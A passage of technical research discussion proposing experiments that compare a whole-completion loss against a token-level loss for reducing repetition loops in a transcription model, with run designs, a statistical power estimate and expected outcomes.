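At the start, a and A are zero, so σ is 0.5 everywhere and both losses produce exactly the same first update. Later, the whole-completion loss produces smaller updates once the total has changed enough, even if a few tokens account for all of the change, while the token loss keeps updating tokens whose probabilities have not changed. The whole-completion loss's updates also tend to shrink sooner, so the researchers would need to try several values of β. Otherwise they might only find out which loss trains the model for longer.

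Four runs would cover both units, each with and without bad completions. In the runs without them, a second good transcription would replace the loop. A fifth run would continue ordinary SFT on the reference transcriptions for the same number of updates, to measure the effect of extra training alone.

The benchmark of 496 pages would be too small to reliably detect a drop from 3% to 1.5%. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,500 test pages for each model and several random seeds for each run. The researchers should count loops under both greedy decoding and sampling.

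If the whole-completion loss produced fewer loops at every reasonable β, that would be the first good evidence for Dharma-AI's conjecture. More likely, both runs that use bad completions would do about equally well and beat the others, since FTPO and unlikelihood training already reduce loops without a whole-completion loss. It is harder to guess how ordinary SFT would do with the same number of extra updates.
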